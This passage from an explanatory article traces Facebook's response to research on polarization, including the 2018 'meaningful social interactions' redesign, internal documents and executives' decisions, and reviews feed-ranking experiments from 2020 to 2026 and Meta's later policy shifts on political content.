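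Rosen replied to the Journal the day after its May 2020 report, accusing it of willfully ignoring critical facts. He listed measures Facebook had taken, beginning with the 2018 redesign of the News Feed, which gave posts from friends and family priority over news, though later documents complicate that example. He wrote that Facebook had also reduced clickbait and links to spammy posts, removed billions of fake accounts, and made it easier to see who was behind political ads. It no longer recommended pages and groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared material that fact-checkers had rated false. Its fact-checking program, launched in December 2016, had grown to more than 60 partners working in over 50 languages. Rosen said some of these steps had cost the company revenue.

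The list shows that Facebook hadn't abandoned the broader problem, and the limits on recommendations relate directly to Lee's 2016 finding about extremist groups. But most of the measures concern content that is false, fake or against the rules, whereas Common Ground dealt with contempt between ordinary users who might break no rules. Rosen's figure of more than 35,000 people working on safety and security includes about 15,000 content reviewers, as Facebook (2020) told the Senate, so the figure is little guide to how many engineers were working on ranking. Horwitz didn't dispute that the company had made improvements, but asked whether they were on the scale its engineers thought necessary.

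### Partisan motives

A Facebook spokesperson denied to Gizmodo that the company had built and then withheld News Feed changes because of their potential effect on any one political party. Internal documents that Gizmodo published in May 2022 cast doubt on at least part of this denial. In a post from August 2019, an employee described an update that would have favored high-quality news, based on polls about which sources users trusted. The employee wrote that Facebook dropped the update to avoid accusations from "some quarters" of "perceived anti-conservative bias". In August 2020, another employee described a proposal to stop inserting posts from highly partisan pages into people's feeds. The public-relations department and the News Feed's policy team appear to have rejected it because they expected "certain political entities" to accuse the company of bias.

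Both documents date from after Facebook shelved Common Ground, and they reflect what employees understood about decisions that others may have made. The denial is also narrow, because an executive who fears being called biased might block a change without caring which party it helps. But the accusations Facebook feared came mainly from one side, and an engineer whose project had just been canceled would have seen little difference between fearing those accusations and favoring that side. When Cameron and colleagues asked about the conflict between the denial and the documents, a spokesperson declined to comment. They found nothing in the documents to suggest a plan to censor conservatives.

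After a November 2020 hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono asked Facebook for a copy of the research the Journal had reported on and a list of the team's recommendations, with what the company had done about each. Facebook supplied neither. Its written answer of December 23 largely repeated Rosen's reply, including his phrase about "isolated initiatives". When asked separately, in a question that cited the 64% figure, whether there had been other research on extremism in groups, Facebook described how it policed groups.

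The one new piece of information in Facebook's answer to Hirono was that the company had carried out another study of polarization in 2018 and 2019. Staff interviewed experts, observed training for people who wanted to moderate conversations in their communities, and analyzed how people used the platform. In 2018 Facebook had also worked with more than 50 outside partners, including academics, peace-builders and former extremists. So some research continued after the company shelved Common Ground, as did the kind of outside partnerships the team had said it would need. The study found that social media "may exacerbate the human tendency to polarize" by spreading information faster, encouraging echo chambers and letting people engage with divisive content. Facebook did not tell Hirono which product changes, if any, had come from the study.

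## Later documents, experiments and Meta's course, 2021 to 2026

In January 2018, while Common Ground was still active, Facebook redesigned the News Feed to raise "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a measure of how much users interacted with one another. Rosen later listed the redesign among the company's steps against polarization. But Facebook's data scientists warned that the redesign was rewarding outrage, according to documents that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

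### The redesign of January 2018

Zuckerberg said the change would bring friends and family closer together, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

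Facebook measured the redesign's success with points. A like was worth one point, a reaction (such as an angry or laughing face) or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a puppy photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while an insulting post with 20 likes and 10 long, furious comments would earn 320.

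The redesign did much of what Facebook wanted. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform had fallen as predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and daily user numbers had mostly improved. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had gotten worse.

That fall Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative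 because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India.

These complaints are limited evidence because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the redesign, and a party that runs nasty posts has an obvious reason to blame the algorithm. The 80% was the party's own estimate. Still, the parties were admitting something unflattering, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from their own work. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula favored.

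If the parties were right, the redesign also changed what people posted. This is one way the forecast on the 2018 slide, that users would see more and more divisive content, could come true.

### Zuckerberg's answer to a proposed fix

Facebook's data scientists came to focus on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

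Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A fix for MSI's side effects could therefore launch only if it did little to reduce MSI. Common Ground's "antigrowth" proposals would have struggled to meet that condition. Rosen published his defense of the redesign about a month after the memo.

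Facebook eventually stopped optimizing for comments and reshares on political content and reduced their effect on all content, according to *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* by Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023). Iyer worked on such problems at Facebook for more than four years. He and Schroeder report that removing some of these incentives had reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation.

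### Other evidence from inside Facebook

The redesign documents mainly concern what people posted and saw, but the former AI researcher who spoke to Hao made a stronger claim about what people came to believe. He said that on any issue, models that maximized engagement learned to show users increasingly extreme views, and that over time they "measurably become more polarized". Hao does not describe a comparison group.

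Hao also describes the Society and AI Lab, a team founded in April 2018 that might have taken over some of Common Ground's work. The team discussed using software to find comments with extreme views and hide them unless a reader chose to see them. That September, Zuckerberg met the team's leader and made bias in AI models its top priority, amid Republican accusations that Facebook was suppressing conservatives. Facebook disputes that it pursued the work on bias to protect its growth, and a spokesperson told Hao that several teams shared the work on how ranking affected misinformation.

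Facebook also tested a remedy internally and found that users were less likely to report comments that diverse audiences had liked. This result supports Common Ground's idea of boosting posts that appeal across political lines. But fewer reports only mean that users objected to less of what they read. They may not have thought any better of their political opponents.

### The company's counterargument

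In autumn 2021, shortly before Haugen appeared on television, Facebook sent its staff a memo titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. The company argued mainly that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and had fallen in several countries where social media was popular. It also pointed out that polarizing content appears in private messaging apps that have no ranking, and that academic research had reached no great consensus.

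These arguments answer the charge that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but not the internal researchers' more modest claim that it made polarization worse in some cases. A product can worsen a problem that existed before it, and other changes that bring people together may hide the effect in a given country. The memo also conceded that the 2018 redesign had made users more likely to see strong views from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate. Its figure for hate speech, about 0.05% of what users saw, excludes contempt that broke no rules.

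### Three experiments during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta employees tested whether ranking itself changes people by giving similar users different feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. They published the first results in July 2023. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The drop in incivility supports the researchers' claim about exposure, but the increase in political content without the usual ranking doesn't fit the idea that the algorithm pushes political fights at everyone.

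Another group of users got feeds without reshared posts, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about current events, because reshares had been bringing them reliable news as well.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the third experiment, which included 23,377 users. For the treated group, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Those sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group.

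None of the three changes had a detectable effect on how much people disliked the other party or on their political opinions. The estimates were also precise. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight of their main measures. (A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers typically vary, so this is a small effect.)

These results count against the theory that people dislike their opponents because Facebook puts them in an echo chamber. They are weaker evidence about the effects of hostile content, because the experiment barely changed how much of it people saw. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of what users saw, or about 1.2 fewer a day out of more than 250. The experiment demoted all sources that shared the user's politics equally, whether they were friends who posted about quilting or partisan pages full of insults.

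Three months is also short. Andrew Guess, a co-author of all three studies, acknowledged in an interview for Grossmann's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023) that some participants had already been on Facebook for more than a decade. Iyer and Schroeder add that changing one person's feed does not change her friends, politicians or news sources. If ranking does its damage by leading politicians to post attacks, as the Polish and Spanish parties suggested, both the treated users and the control group would be affected. Iyer's former job gives him a stake in this argument, but the limitation is real, and the researchers who ran the studies accept it.

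Another objection is that, for part of the experiment, the control group's feed was ranked by an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. Facebook had made emergency changes around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content, but it may also have made the normal algorithm look less harmful in other ways. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

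### Demoting hostile posts

Later researchers worked without the platforms' cooperation by using browser extensions, which can rearrange a volunteer's feed before it appears on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one on X during the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025 under a different title. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post that expressed at least four.

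The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes to feeds in the first three, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. It moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%, and showed other participants more of them than usual. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in dislike between the parties. Those who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

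This is the clearest evidence that hostile posts make people dislike their opponents. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The study also didn't test how long the change lasted. About a third of the posts in participants' feeds were political, while civic content makes up about 7% of what the median US Facebook user sees, so the same change would probably have a smaller effect on Facebook.

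In the study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the theory that engagement ranking favors hostility itself. On X, at least, ranking by engagement may promote hostility mostly by promoting politics.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test that included Facebook. For up to six months from September 2024, 9,386 volunteers used an extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned each person to normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives, dislike of the other side fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points, partly because they became a little cooler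 toward their own.

Two of the five alternatives had statistically significant effects individually. One promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and demoted insults and moral outrage. The other added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence.

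An average effect of 0.027 is tiny, and well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out across all their measures. But they calculated that they could detect changes as small as 0.019 in dislike of the other party. The two experiments' results therefore probably differ because of what each experiment changed. Nyhan and colleagues demoted people who shared the user's politics, while most of the 2024 alternatives selected posts by how they discussed politics or whom they would appeal to.

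The effect could plausibly be larger if a platform adopted such a change for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave politicians no reason to post differently. Nobody has tested this. Each volunteer's new ranking also ran on all three sites at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from Facebook.

### The cross-party proposal and its cost

One of the five alternatives closely resembled Common Ground's proposal to boost posts that people of different ideologies liked. It replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find valuable and engaging. It seemed to reduce dislike slightly, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This was a fair test of the general idea but not of Facebook's version, which would have used people's actual likes, shares and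 comments.

Ranking by cross-party approval can also push down controversial topics. Few posts about abortion please both sides, even polite ones, while a post about repairing a local bridge might easily. A feed ranked this way could become more pleasant partly by showing less of what people disagree about. Common Ground had wanted people to keep disagreeing, but with less contempt, so its proposal could have worked against one of its own principles.

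The alternatives reduced active time on Facebook by an average of about 22 seconds a day (0.37 minutes) and increased it on X by about 19 seconds. Zuckerberg's condition of no "material tradeoff" doesn't make clear whether he would have accepted such a loss on Facebook. Although the alternatives made users less hostile, users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

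### Reducing the influence of extreme users

Brady, Doyle and colleagues tested an idea close to Sparing Sharing in another experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026). They built feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users got a chronological feed, a feed ranked by engagement, or a feed that reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. The third feed did not take into account what anyone wrote. It limited the reach of certain posters, whereas Sparing Sharing limited the weight of hyperactive users' responses.

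Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much the two parties disliked each other. The feed that gave extreme users less influence contained less toxic and political material than the engagement feed, and people enjoyed Bluesky more with it. This suggests that Gomez Uribe, the engineer behind Sparing Sharing, was right that a rule limiting users' influence could reduce hostile content without anyone having to define hostility.

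Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, whichever feed they had. Small groups did most of the posting and responding. This fits the possibility that the "attraction to divisiveness" on Facebook's 2018 slide partly reflected the habits of the platform's heaviest users.

The study is less informative about whether people's own feelings changed. Its main questions were about what participants thought other people felt, and participants' own dislike of the other party was only an exploratory measure. It also can't show that users would stay on a calmer platform, because participants had to log in twice a day and post or respond at least three times a week.

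### Dislike and opinions

Common Ground's concern about vilification is better supported now than it was in 2018. Several experiments have found that ranking affects how much hostility people see, and two found small effects on how people feel about their opponents.

The claim by Hao's source, a former Facebook researcher, that engagement ranking makes people's opinions more extreme has much less support. The 2020 experiments looked for changes in opinions and found none. Stray and colleagues also cite a study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. It had mixed results for political opinions and found no change in dislike of the other side. The former researcher may have seen something that shorter experiments miss, but no one can judge that unless his team's studies become public.

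### Meta's policy on politics since 2021

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook began to reduce political content in people's feeds, saying that users had asked for this. It also permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups, which it had first done as an emergency measure for the election. The permanent halt went further than anything Common Ground is known to have proposed for the recommendation tools, and came about five years after Monica Lee had warned that those tools were steering people into extremist groups.

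That August, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw News Feed ranking, told the Journal that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Facebook's data scientists had been making much the same argument for at least two years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how news also became harder to find on the site.

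Showing people less politics is a cruder remedy than those the Common Ground team considered, because it reduces civil arguments and useful news along with hostile arguments. It does spare the company from judging which arguments are civil.

Meta reversed the policy in January 2025 and began bringing political content back into people's feeds, showing more of it to users who seemed to want it. Joel Kaplan, whom the company had just promoted to head of global affairs, announced the change and called the earlier approach too blunt. He also announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking program, which Rosen had cited in the company's defense in 2020.

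Kaplan replaced the fact-checkers with a system in which users write notes correcting misleading posts. Meta would publish a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rated it helpful. This resembles Common Ground's proposal to boost posts with cross-party appeal, but Meta applied the principle to the notes rather than to the ranking of posts.
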